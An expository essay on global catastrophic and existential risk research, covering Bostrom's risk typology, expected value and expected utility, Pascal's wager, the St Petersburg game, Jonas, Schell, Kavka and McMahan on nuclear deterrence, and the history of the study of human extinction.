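# Global catastrophic risk research: its philosophical roots and its methods for deciding under uncertainty

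## What catastrophic-risk research studies, and the decision concepts it uses

Global catastrophic risk research is the study of events that could seriously harm people across the whole world, such as pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and large asteroid impacts. Researchers estimate how likely such events are and how much damage they would do, and ask how much a society should give up to make them less likely. That last question belongs partly to decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Much of the vocabulary of catastrophic-risk research also comes from decision theory.

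Asteroid defence is a convenient case, because governments already pay for it. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth. NASA (2026) reported that the telescope was still in development in October 2026. By then, a congressional committee had proposed $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). Whether such sums are too small is an open question in both politics and philosophy. At a hearing covered by The Space Review, the congressman George Whitesides asked whether NASA should spend more, given what an impact could do to civilisation.

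Answering Whitesides requires estimates of the damage an impact would do, its probability, and how far the money would lower that probability. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) put the rate of collisions with bodies a kilometre or more across at about one every 500,000 years. For someone who knows only that rate, and nothing about what telescopes have found, the chance of a collision in the next century is about 1 in 5,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the impact would kill a billion people, and that a century of searching and preparation at $300 million a year would halve its probability. The programme would then cost $30 billion and lower the probability of a billion deaths by 1 in 10,000, which averts 100,000 deaths on average at $300,000 each. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would avert 10,000 deaths on average at $3 million each, even though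 the asteroids would be just as dangerous.

But multiplying the estimates is itself a choice, because they do not determine a budget without a rule for combining them. A government that ignored every chance smaller than 1 in 1,000 would spend nothing, even if it accepted all these estimates. A government that followed maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, would not use the probabilities.

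### Global catastrophic and existential risks

The term "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp boundary. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) apply it to any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They include a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, even if some region escapes it, and exclude one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses, such as a major earthquake. They leave the definition vague between those points. The Black Death and both world wars would qualify. The legal definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which Congress enacted in 2022, is about as loose. It covers events that could significantly harm human civilisation, or set it back, worldwide.

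Bostrom and Cirkovic treat these varied dangers as one subject partly because they share mechanisms. A large asteroid, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and alter the climate, and in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes afterwards, as social order breaks down. Their other reason is practical: attention and money are limited, and a precaution against one danger can create another, so somebody has to compare the dangers with each other.

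Bostrom drew a grid for such comparisons. One axis is scope (how many people a risk affects), and the other is intensity, later called "severity" (how badly it affects each of them). Probability would be a third axis. The 2002 version had six cells, because a risk could be personal, local or global in scope and either endurable or terminal in intensity. People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, whereas a terminal one kills or irreversibly cripples them. The fuller version below comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), in which "crushing" replaces "terminal".

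| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational (all or nearly all future generations) | One Picasso painting destroyed | Cultural heritage destroyed | **Existential risk** |
| Trans-generational (many generations) | One beetle species lost | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | One extra vehicle in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
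| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Global catastrophic risks are those of at least global scope and at least endurable severity. Existential risks are the subset with the greatest scope and severity. A war that killed two billion people would therefore be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity eventually recovered.

*A New Typology of Risks*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that the grid combines space and time on one axis. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a harm spreads, while the generational labels describe how long it lasts. The criticism seems right, since the permanent loss of one people's language, for example, is local in space and pan-generational in time, and has no obvious cell. But the problem matters little in the top right-hand corner, where the effects are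 both worldwide and permanent.

Bostrom's 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive, because these could remove most of the future that an early extinction would remove. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives three such cases. In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic reduces humanity to a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the second, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, and most people who ever live afterwards live badly. In the third, extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

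Bostrom's 2013 classification is similar but more abstract. Besides extinction, it includes three outcomes defined in terms of "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches technological maturity. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches it, but in an irreparably bad form. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects, then permanently loses them.

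The American statute uses a simpler definition based on extinction alone, in which "existential risk" means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Greaves finds such definitions too narrow for the reason just given, and in some respects too wide. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be premature extinction. It also need not be a loss if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species with comparable intelligence and capacity for well-being. The broader definition is hard to apply because it depends on permanence, and nobody living shortly after a totalitarian takeover could be certain that the regime would last forever. Greaves therefore explores definitions on which an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it greatly lowers the value that one should expect the future to have. All of these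 definitions leave open how bad extinction would be, which Greaves notes is controversial.

### Frequency and degree of belief

"Probability" here can mean either a frequency, which is the proportion of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases, or a credence (degree of belief), which is a number between 0 and 1 for how confident someone is that something will happen. Credences for a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1, and a sensible person changes them as evidence comes in. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom takes the relevant probability to be, roughly, the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available.

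Where there are good records, frequency guides belief. If impacts of some size have come once per thousand years on average, with no trend or cycle, then Bostrom and Cirkovic think it reasonable to assign about 0.1 per cent to an impact in the next year. But new evidence can change a reasonable person's credence without changing the long-run frequency. If astronomers plot the orbits of nine tenths of the large asteroids near the Earth and find none on a collision course, credence in an impact this century should drop to around a tenth of its former level, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000 in the earlier example. Each asteroid either is or is not on a collision course, so much of the remaining "risk" reflects our ignorance about which.

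Counting past cases cannot give the probability of an unprecedented event. The recorded frequency of human extinction is zero, and it would be zero whether the danger had been slight or severe, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, and in that sense the objective chance was nil. But the people deciding whether to go ahead did not know this, and Bostrom concludes that the test carried an existential risk at the time, in the only sense that can guide a decision. Similarly, it can be rational to stay out of an empty cave if, for all a traveller knows, it may contain a lion.

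### Prospects, expected value and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an uncertain option as a prospect: a list of its possible outcomes with the probability of each. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂, … vₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, which add up to 1, then the expected value of the prospect is

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay in an online textbook on utilitarianism, has a simple example. Charity A will certainly save one person. Charity B has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people and will otherwise save nobody. If the value of a rescue is the number of lives saved, the sums are:

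- Charity A: 1 × 1 = **1**
- Charity B: (0.01 × 1,000) + (0.99 × 0) = **10**

Maximising expected value therefore means choosing B. Charity A is a "safe bet" in the literature's terms, and B resembles a "long shot", though real long shots in this field have far smaller probabilities and far larger payoffs. A well-known special case of this way of comparing policies is Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

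The term "expected value" can be misleading. Charity B's expected value is ten lives saved, but it will save either 1,000 people or none. Ten is the average over many repetitions of the choice. A donor who faced the choice on 1,000 independent occasions would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of saving more people by always choosing B than by always choosing A. But a donor who faces it only once and chooses B has a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. Existential catastrophes are the extreme case of a choice without repeats, so any argument for using expected value there has to rest on something other than long-run averages.

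Expected utility is the same kind of sum with one change. In place of each value v it has a utility u(v), a number for how much weight the outcome receives in the decision. Utility should go up when value goes up, but it need not go up in proportion. Take a decision-maker whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. Charity A then has an expected utility of 1. Charity B has 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, and the ranking is reversed. This decision-maker would switch to B only if its chance of success rose above roughly 3.2 per cent, whereas someone who maximises expected value would switch at 0.1 per cent. Both agree that 1,000 lives are worth more than one, and they differ over how much risk to accept for the larger number. (The essay on tiny probabilities uses "expected utility" for the calculation that favours B, because it lets utility equal the number of lives.)

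Some comparisons come out the same whichever utility function one picks. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Two options from the same essay illustrate this:

- Option 1: a 50 per cent chance of saving one life and a 50 per cent chance of saving three.
- Option 2: a 50 per cent chance of saving one life and a 50 per cent chance of saving two.

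Both options are certain to save at least one life, and both have an even chance of saving at least two. Only Option 1 can save three, so it dominates. The utility function makes no difference because expected utility can be built up one life at a time. The first life saved adds u(1) − u(0), weighted by the probability of saving at least one; the second adds u(2) − u(1), weighted by the probability of saving at least two; and so on. Each step is positive if more lives are better, and the dominating option has at least as large a weight on each.

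Neither charity dominates the other, because A is more likely to save at least one person (100 per cent against 1 per cent) and B is more likely to save at least two. Dominance also does not settle whether to spend on asteroid defence, because the spending leaves the world slightly poorer in the likely case that no asteroid comes and far better off in the unlikely case that one does.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

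The example specified a 1 per cent chance for Charity B. Suppose instead that the donor can say only that the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20. The expected number of lives saved is then between 0.1 and 50, a range that includes Charity A's figure of 1. The donor therefore cannot choose between the charities by maximising expected value without first narrowing the range of probabilities or settling on a single one.

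Economists often speak of decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not. The phrase "global catastrophic risk" does not fit this usage well, because the probabilities of many such events are unknown. Bostrom and Cirkovic give the examples of a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon within the next decade and a global totalitarian regime before the end of the century. There is no rigorous way to arrive at a probability for either, so analysts rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement. They can then treat the resulting degree of belief like any other probability and calculate with it, or they can work with the whole range of plausible probabilities. Specialists speak of "deep uncertainty" when the parties cannot agree even on which model of the world to use.

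Bostrom and Cirkovic regard the difference as one of degree, with asteroids near the well-measured end, and they warn that a field confined to measurable risks would leave out many of the largest. Even for asteroids, not everything is well measured. Craters and sky surveys constrain the probability of an impact fairly tightly, but the budget also depends on how many people would survive one and how reliably a deflection mission would work, and nobody has yet had to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

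## Philosophers on gambling with enormous losses, from Pascal to nuclear deterrence

The practice of multiplying values by probabilities dates from the mid-seventeenth century, when French mathematicians worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game of chance. One of them, Blaise Pascal, later applied the same reasoning to eternal life, the largest stake he could think of. His friends published the argument in 1670, eight years after his death, in the *Pensées*, a collection of his fragments.

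### Pascal's wager

Pascal supposed that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and asked what a sensible gambler would do. He wrote the argument in prose, but it fits in a small table:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Try to believe** | Infinite gain | Small cost |
| **Do not try** | No infinite gain | No cost |

Let *p* be the probability that God exists and *c* the burden of a religious life, for which Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of getting up early on Sundays. The expected value of trying to believe is then *p* × ∞ − *c*, which is infinite for any *p* above zero, so the gambler needs to know only that God's existence is possible, not how probable it is. Pascal advised people who could not believe at will to begin by taking part in religious rituals, which would at least improve their chances.

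That advice points to a weakness in the argument. If any chance of coming to believe has infinite expected value, so does every action that leaves such a chance open. Rendall quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's example of someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger. This person may still end up believing in God, and that small probability multiplied by infinity is again infinite. Even a deliberate effort to disbelieve would have the same expected value, because it might fail. Another objection, known as "many gods", is that some other god might exist and reserve a special hell for followers of Pascal's God. A religious life would then carry a chance of infinite loss as well as infinite gain, so its expected value would be undefined.

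Both objections depend on the stakes being infinite. Rendall argues that human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so the probabilities matter again. Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it has an expected toll of eight million deaths, whereas a policy with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance has an expected toll of 8,000. If the loss were infinite, both policies would have the same infinite expected loss.

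The part of the wager that survives is the distinction between what is probably true and what one has most reason to do. Rendall illustrates this with a case adapted from the economist Martin Weitzman. One adviser puts the chance that a house will burn down this year at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The owner is 60 per cent confident in the lower figure. Insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. At the lower figure, its expected value is only $50, so the owner should not buy it. But the owner's overall probability of a fire is (0.6 × 0.0001) + (0.4 × 0.001) = 0.00046, which raises the expected value to $230. The owner should therefore buy the insurance, even though the adviser who gave the higher figure is, in the owner's view, probably wrong. In the same way, a government can have good reason to prepare for a catastrophe that it does not expect.

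### The Port-Royal Logic

Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, two theologians from Pascal's religious circle at the abbey of Port-Royal, published a logic textbook in 1662. In the last chapter, they complained that people who fear a harm usually consider only how bad it would be. Their example was people terrified of thunder. If these people fear death, their fear is excessive, because lightning kills perhaps one person in two million. Arnauld and Nicole advised readers to weigh a harm by its probability as well as its severity.

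They illustrated the method with a lottery in which ten players stake one coin each and the winner takes all ten. Each player has nine chances in ten of losing one coin and one in ten of gaining nine, so the game is fair: (0.1 × 9) − (0.9 × 1) = 0. The asteroid calculation, which multiplied a billion deaths by a change in probability, applies the same rule to a disaster.

But Arnauld and Nicole made an exception for infinite things. They wrote that no worldly advantage can equal salvation, that nobody should weigh one against the other, and that the slightest improvement in one's chance of being saved is worth more than all the goods of the world combined. Pascal gave later thinking about catastrophe the idea that a large enough stake can make a small probability decisive. The *Logic* added a method for ordinary dangers, which gives less weight to improbable harms, and the idea that some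 stakes lie outside that method.

### The St Petersburg game

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli found in 1713 that the method runs into trouble even when the stakes are only money. In the usual modern version of his problem, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 ducats if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The expected value is

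1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. Someone who maximised expected money would therefore pay any price for a single game. Yet the player has a 75 per cent chance of winning no more than 4 ducats, and few people would pay even 20.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in 1738, in the journal of the academy at St Petersburg, from which the game takes its name. He argued that an extra ducat matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and more exactly that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has. Utility then rises with the logarithm of wealth. For a player who owns nothing else, the expected utility of the game is

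1/2 × log 2 + 1/4 × log 4 + 1/8 × log 8 + … = 2 log 2 = log 4,

so the game is worth exactly as much as a sure 4 ducats. On the same formula, a player with 1,000 ducats should pay up to about 11 for it, and a player with a million should pay up to about 21.

This answer does not transfer easily to catastrophes. A person's second million ducats may well matter less to them than the first, but it is far from obvious that the second million people saved from a disaster matter less than the first million. Losses raise another problem. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so someone with this utility function would refuse any bet with a chance of total ruin, however small the chance and however large the finite prize. Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth, even a beggar's, and said that only a person starving to death has nothing. His formula therefore makes starvation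 infinitely bad, which brings back the reasoning of Pascal's wager with an infinite loss in place of an infinite gain.

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus had made the simpler proposal of treating very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. The French naturalist Buffon set a threshold in 1777. He calculated from mortality tables that a healthy man of 56 had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within a day, and thought that such a man ignored the danger. Buffon concluded that any smaller probability should count as zero. In the St Petersburg game, the first head has a 1 in 8,192 chance of coming on the thirteenth toss and a 1 in 16,384 chance of coming on the fourteenth. This threshold therefore leaves only the first thirteen terms of the sum, which makes the game worth 13 ducats.

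But the result depends on how the player groups the possible outcomes. The chance that the game lasts more than thirteen tosses is also 1 in 8,192, so a player who treats all the longer games as one outcome cannot ignore them. Likewise, Buffon would ignore the 1 in 500,000 chance of a large asteroid impact in any single year, but not the 1 in 5,000 chance over a century. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, describes a regulator who ignores a trivial risk from each of many chemicals and so accepts a combined risk that is not trivial. Philosophers who still defend versions of the proposal have to say how to group outcomes as well as where to set the threshold.

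### Jonas and Schell on the right to gamble

The enormous stakes in these arguments were either religious or, like the later prizes in the St Petersburg game, more than any casino could pay. Nuclear weapons provided a real case of enormous stakes. They also raised the question of whose stake was being gambled, which does not arise when gamblers play with their own money.

Hans Jonas took up that question in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), in a part of the second chapter on "the element of wager in human action". Jonas was a German-born Jewish philosopher who left Germany in 1933 and later taught in New York. He thought modern technology had given people the power to do worldwide and irreversible damage, while their ability to predict the results lagged behind.

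Jonas argued that every action is partly a bet, because nobody fully controls its consequences. People may stake their own property, because it is theirs to lose. But almost every action also risks something that belongs to others, and banning this completely would make action impossible. Jonas therefore limited the size of the stake, arguing that nobody may risk everything other people have, above all their lives, to make the world better. A statesman may do so only to avert a supreme evil, for example by going to war when the alternative is the nation's destruction or enslavement. Jonas allowed this exception because he thought people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

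The existence of humanity falls under a stricter rule. Individuals arguably have a right to end their own lives, but Jonas denied that humanity has one, so the bet would be impermissible even if everyone now alive agreed to it. In a passage quoted in *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), he reasoned that there can be responsibility in the world only while there are human beings, so the first responsibility is to keep that possibility open. He therefore held that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be a stake, as quoted by a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books.

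In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jefferson McMahan (1986) reached a similar conclusion without Jonas's metaphysics. Supporters of nuclear weapons could argue that, since each citizen should be willing to risk death for the country, all should be willing to risk nuclear destruction together. McMahan replied that a person may be willing to die for the country only on the assumption that others will survive, so each citizen's willingness to risk their own life does not imply that all are willing to risk everyone's.

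Jonas also argued that a bad forecast should take priority over a good one. One reason was that evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate many failures for each success, but a civilisation that makes very large changes cannot risk even one failure of the largest kind. Another was that technological developments gather momentum, so people who are free to take the first step may not be free to stop after it. He also thought that what people already are, as the product of a long evolution, is too valuable to stake on an improvement. He gave this priority only to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", as opposed to "mere fearful fantasies" (as quoted by Rendall). Jonas anticipated the complaint that prophets of doom are usually wrong. He answered that people make such prophecies to prevent the disaster, and that it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because it did not happen.

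The rule may forbid too much, since almost any action could conceivably end in disaster. Rendall mentions a case, adapted from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which television signals attract hostile visitors from space. The word "essence" also widens the ban to anything that might degrade human nature. Rendall proposes to confine the rule to a small number of dangers, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change, where the mechanism is well understood and there is good reason to think one course of action more dangerous than the other. This restriction makes the rule usable, but it brings back a comparison of probabilities.

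The American journalist Jonathan Schell applied a similar principle to nuclear weapons in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He accepted that nobody could show that a nuclear war would cause human extinction. But extinction was possible, and he compared the stake to an infinite quantity, any fraction of which is still infinite. He added that a species that loses this bet never gets another chance. He concluded that once people learn that a nuclear war might end the species, they have no right to gamble and must treat the possibility as if it were a certainty.

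Schell's comparison with infinity has the same defect as Pascal's. Disarmament also carries some chance of a nuclear war, for instance if a later crisis sets off a hurried race to rearm, so with infinite stakes the two policies would again be equally bad. His point about having no second chance is stronger because it does not depend on infinity, but it shows only that the stakes are special, not which policy puts less at risk. When McMahan wrote his essay in the spring of 1983, most scientists seemed to think that a nuclear war would not cause extinction. Before publication, he added that research on "nuclear winter", the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, had made extinction look much more likely. This greatly strengthens the case against nuclear weapons for someone who weighs harms by their probability, but Schell had already considered the bare possibility of extinction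 decisive.

### Kavka's choice between two disasters

Defenders of nuclear deterrence thought that giving it up would also risk a catastrophe, because the Soviet Union might then dominate the world. In a 1980 paper in *Theory and Decision*, the American philosopher Gregory Kavka asked what a superpower should do if it cared about the good of all humanity. He described the decision as a choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of domination by the rival, which he considered the lesser disaster.

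Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence carries a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, that disarmament carries a 20 per cent chance of Soviet domination, and that neither policy risks the other disaster. Disarmament then has the smaller expected loss if war would be more than four times as bad as domination, and deterrence does if it would be less. Kavka objected to using expected utility here because nobody had reliable figures for the probabilities or for how much worse a war would be.

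Maximin favours disarmament because the worst outcome of disarmament is domination, while deterrence could end in nuclear war. It would still favour disarmament if domination were certain to follow and deterrence had only a one in a million chance of ending in war. Kavka thought that people in this situation know which probability is larger, and maximin does not use that knowledge.

Kavka therefore proposed a new rule for what he called "two-dimensional uncertainty", where the chooser has no reliable figures for the utilities or the probabilities but can rank them confidently. Under his disaster avoidance principle, which McMahan quotes, someone choosing between potential disasters in this condition is rational to select the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". In the example, deterrence has a 5 per cent chance of disaster and disarmament 20 per cent, so the principle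 favours deterrence. Kavka concluded that even a utilitarian, who judges policies by their effects on everyone's welfare, could accept nuclear deterrence.

The principle is plausible only within limits. Kavka conceded that it loses its force when the graver disaster is likely. If deterrence had a 90 per cent chance of ending in war and disarmament a 95 per cent chance of ending in domination, avoiding disaster would be, in his words, "a rather forlorn hope", and it would matter more to end up with the lesser disaster. The principle also works best when the two disasters are roughly equal in gravity. If war were 5,000 times as bad as domination, the expected loss in the original example would be 250 units under deterrence and 0.2 under disarmament, yet the principle would still favour deterrence. It is hard to maintain that the disasters are roughly equal if one of them might be human extinction.

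McMahan raised a different difficulty. Either policy could lead to either disaster, so there are four probabilities to consider. Kavka assumed that war is less likely under deterrence than domination is under disarmament. But war may also be less likely under disarmament than domination is under deterrence. In that case, the rankings alone do not show which policy has the smaller total risk.

McMahan preferred a rule that ranks one policy above another if it lowers the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the probability of a significantly less bad one. The rule applies when the rise is not significantly greater than the fall and no other bad effects tip the balance. The made-up figures below compare the two rules, assuming that war and domination cannot both happen. All three rows fit the rankings just described.

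| Deterrence: war + domination | Disarmament: war + domination | Kavka's principle | McMahan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% + 2% = 7% | 1% + 20% = 21% | Deterrence | No verdict |
| 15% + 8% = 23% | 1% + 20% = 21% | Disarmament | Disarmament |
| 15% + 8% = 23% | 1% + 24% = 25% | Deterrence | Disarmament |

In the top row, disarmament makes war 4 percentage points less likely and domination 18 points more likely, so McMahan's condition fails. In the middle row, it makes war 14 points less likely and domination 12 points more likely, and both rules favour disarmament. The rules conflict only in the bottom row, where the increase for domination (16 points) is slightly greater than the decrease for war (14 points). So for most estimates, the choice of rule matters less than the estimates themselves.

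Much of McMahan's essay therefore concerns the estimates. He argued that deterrence had a significant probability of ending in nuclear war within about 30 years. In his view, it encouraged weapons suited to a first strike, a race for new technology, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries and mutual hatred, and false alarms were frequent. He thought disarmament would remove most of these dangers. He granted that it might invite nuclear blackmail, but thought the Soviet Union would be wary of provoking the United States and others into building new arsenals, and would struggle to govern a large and hostile population. There was little direct evidence for these judgements about Soviet behaviour, and a reader who doubted them could accept McMahan's rule and still favour deterrence.

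He also conceded that Kavka's principle might be the better guide in some cases. If disarmament made Soviet domination almost certain, it could be rational to keep deterrence because it offered a chance of avoiding both disasters. But McMahan held that the worse nuclear war would be compared with domination, the larger the acceptable increase in the risk of domination. He thought nuclear war would be far worse because it could prevent future generations from existing, and he drew partly on the philosopher Derek Parfit to defend that claim.

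### Documented influence and mere resemblance

Some of the links between these writers are documented. Jonas called his own principle a variant of Pascal's wager without its self-interest. McMahan cited Schell, Kavka and Parfit. Rendall used both Pascal and Jonas to argue for strong action on climate change. Philosophers who write about tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes still cite Pascal's wager and the St Petersburg game as early versions of their problem.

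Jonas's connection with the precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious threats before the science is settled, is looser than some accounts suggest. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, points out that Jonas never used the German legal term for it. The principle supports provisional measures that governments adjust as knowledge improves, but Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away and that the mere possibility of the worst case was enough to justify action.

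Kavka's influence is harder to trace. Stefánsson sorts catastrophic risks by whether people know the probabilities, know only how they compare, or know neither, and the middle category is close to Kavka's two-dimensional uncertainty. But Stefánsson's article does not cite Kavka or include disaster avoidance among the rules it discusses for such cases. Bostrom's maxipok rule is similar in form to disaster avoidance, but this is not evidence that Bostrom borrowed from Kavka, and the two rules can recommend different choices. Kavka's principle gives equal weight to avoiding nuclear war and avoiding Soviet domination, whereas maxipok would disregard a period of domination that humanity later recovered from.

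### A term in the sum or a limit on the stakes

Kavka and McMahan disagreed about deterrence, but both weighed the two disasters against each other. Other critics of deterrence thought that some risks are wrong to impose whatever the trade-off. Kavka replied to several of them in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. They mainly criticized an argument separate from the disaster avoidance principle. That argument concerned whether a government may sincerely intend a retaliation that would kill millions of innocent people if that intention prevents an attack. Anthony Kenny held that forming the intention is wrong unless the government is certain that it will never have to act on it. Douglas Lackey required near certainty, because the retaliation would be so terrible. Kavka answered that the acceptable risk must also depend on how terrible the attack would be.

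Gerald Dworkin objected on behalf of the people under threat, arguing that a government may put them at risk only if it can show that they benefit from the policy overall. Kavka thought this far too strict, because a quarantine does not have to benefit the infected people it confines, and people who never drive bear some of the danger from cars. These are fair counterexamples to a general ban, but neither puts everyone at risk at once, which is the case Jonas wanted to rule out.

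Kavka also held that preventing a great deal of harm can override moral rules. He restricted this to cases where people would suffer serious injustice if nobody acted, and where acting carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Kavka therefore thought the prospect of catastrophe loosens the limits on what a government may do, while Jonas thought it creates a new one.

Stefánsson illustrates the difference between the two approaches with a hypothetical project that would raise the world's income by 0.1 per cent but carries some probability of human extinction. Anyone who maximises expected utility must accept the project if that probability is low enough. Stefánsson notes that many people find this hard to accept, but that people also take a small risk of dying when they cross the road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Jonas could reply that people who cross the road are risking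 only their own lives.

Rendall tries to reconcile the approaches by reading Jonas's ban as a practical rule. On this reading, governments should refuse such gambles without calculating, because refusing will usually have the higher expected value. Bertrand reads the ban as an absolute moral obligation. The two readings lead to different decisions when a calculation clearly favours taking the risk, because only a practical rule can have exceptions. An absolute ban also gives no guidance when every available option carries some chance of extinction, as both deterrence and disarmament did.

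## How the study of human extinction became a research field

Jonas, Schell and McMahan all assumed that humanity could die out and that this would be a permanent loss. Hardly anyone believed either claim before the eighteenth century. *Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan 2020) traces the change to the Enlightenment, while *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres 2024) places more emphasis on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The two histories are compatible, because extinction became conceivable long before anyone could treat it as a practical danger.

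### What people had to believe first

Before human extinction could be studied, naturalists had to accept that species die out and that humans could be one of them. Most rejected the idea of extinction until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, which no longer existed. Beard and Torres credit Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with closing the supposed gap between humans and the rest of nature. But the theory of evolution also encouraged complacency, since many Victorians expected more advanced descendants to replace humanity and worried more about degeneration than extinction.

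Moynihan describes an older doctrine, the principle of plenitude, which gave people a reason not to see extinction as a loss. It held that nature never permanently loses anything that can exist. Whatever perished would return in time or already existed on another world, so the destruction of the Earth would not matter much. Religious stories about the end of the world gave a similar assurance, because they ended with survivors, an afterlife or a new cycle of creation. The assurance disappeared when philosophers separated facts about nature from judgements about what ought to exist, because they then had no reason to think nature guaranteed that valuable things would exist, or would return once lost.

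People also needed a way to reason about dangers that nobody had seen, and probability theory gave them one. By the 1770s, scholars were calculating the odds that a comet would hit the Earth. For a long time these calculations were only a curiosity. Lord Byron, whose poem "Darkness" (1816) imagines a lifeless Earth, reportedly wondered whether people might one day use steam power to throw mountains at an approaching comet.

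Until the second half of the twentieth century, according to Beard and Torres, the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual running down of the universe. Even in the late 1980s, it was unclear whether past mass extinctions were real or an illusion created by gaps in the fossil record. Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed in 1980 that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by filling the stratosphere with dust. The identification of a huge crater in Mexico in 1990 convinced most scientists that global catastrophes had happened.

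### Scientists and the bomb

Nuclear weapons made extinction a matter for governments. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945. Its Doomsday Clock first appeared in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test (Beard and Bronson, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, 2023). It reached two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. The Clock's setting expresses a judgement about how dangerous the world has become, not a probability.

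In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and several other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They expected radioactive fallout to kill most victims slowly, though they admitted that nobody knew how far it would spread. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and did background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. By the 1980s, scientists still warned that nuclear war could cause human extinction, but the main fear had shifted from fallout to nuclear winter.

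These scientists usually followed one danger along one chain of causes, for example from nuclear war to burning cities, soot in the stratosphere and famine. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological" approach, after the medical term for the study of causes. It suited campaigning but showed little about how well a society might cope. Many of the scientists opposed preparations such as civil defence, partly because they doubted these would work and partly because preparing for a disaster might weaken the pressure to prevent it.

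### Leslie's book and Bostrom's paper

The philosopher John Leslie surveyed the dangers together in *The End of the World* (1996), drawing on probability theory and on ethics, which he thought was needed to judge how bad extinction would be. He defended the doomsday argument, a disputed statistical argument that people underestimate the chance of early extinction. He also included "risks from philosophy" among the hazards, because he thought a mistaken ethical theory could help to cause extinction. These included anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, and negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering and might therefore favour a world with nobody in it.

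Beard and Torres date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier writers had mostly studied particular threats, or only extinction and collapse. Bostrom grouped the threats by what they would do to humanity's potential and used degrees of belief where no frequencies existed.

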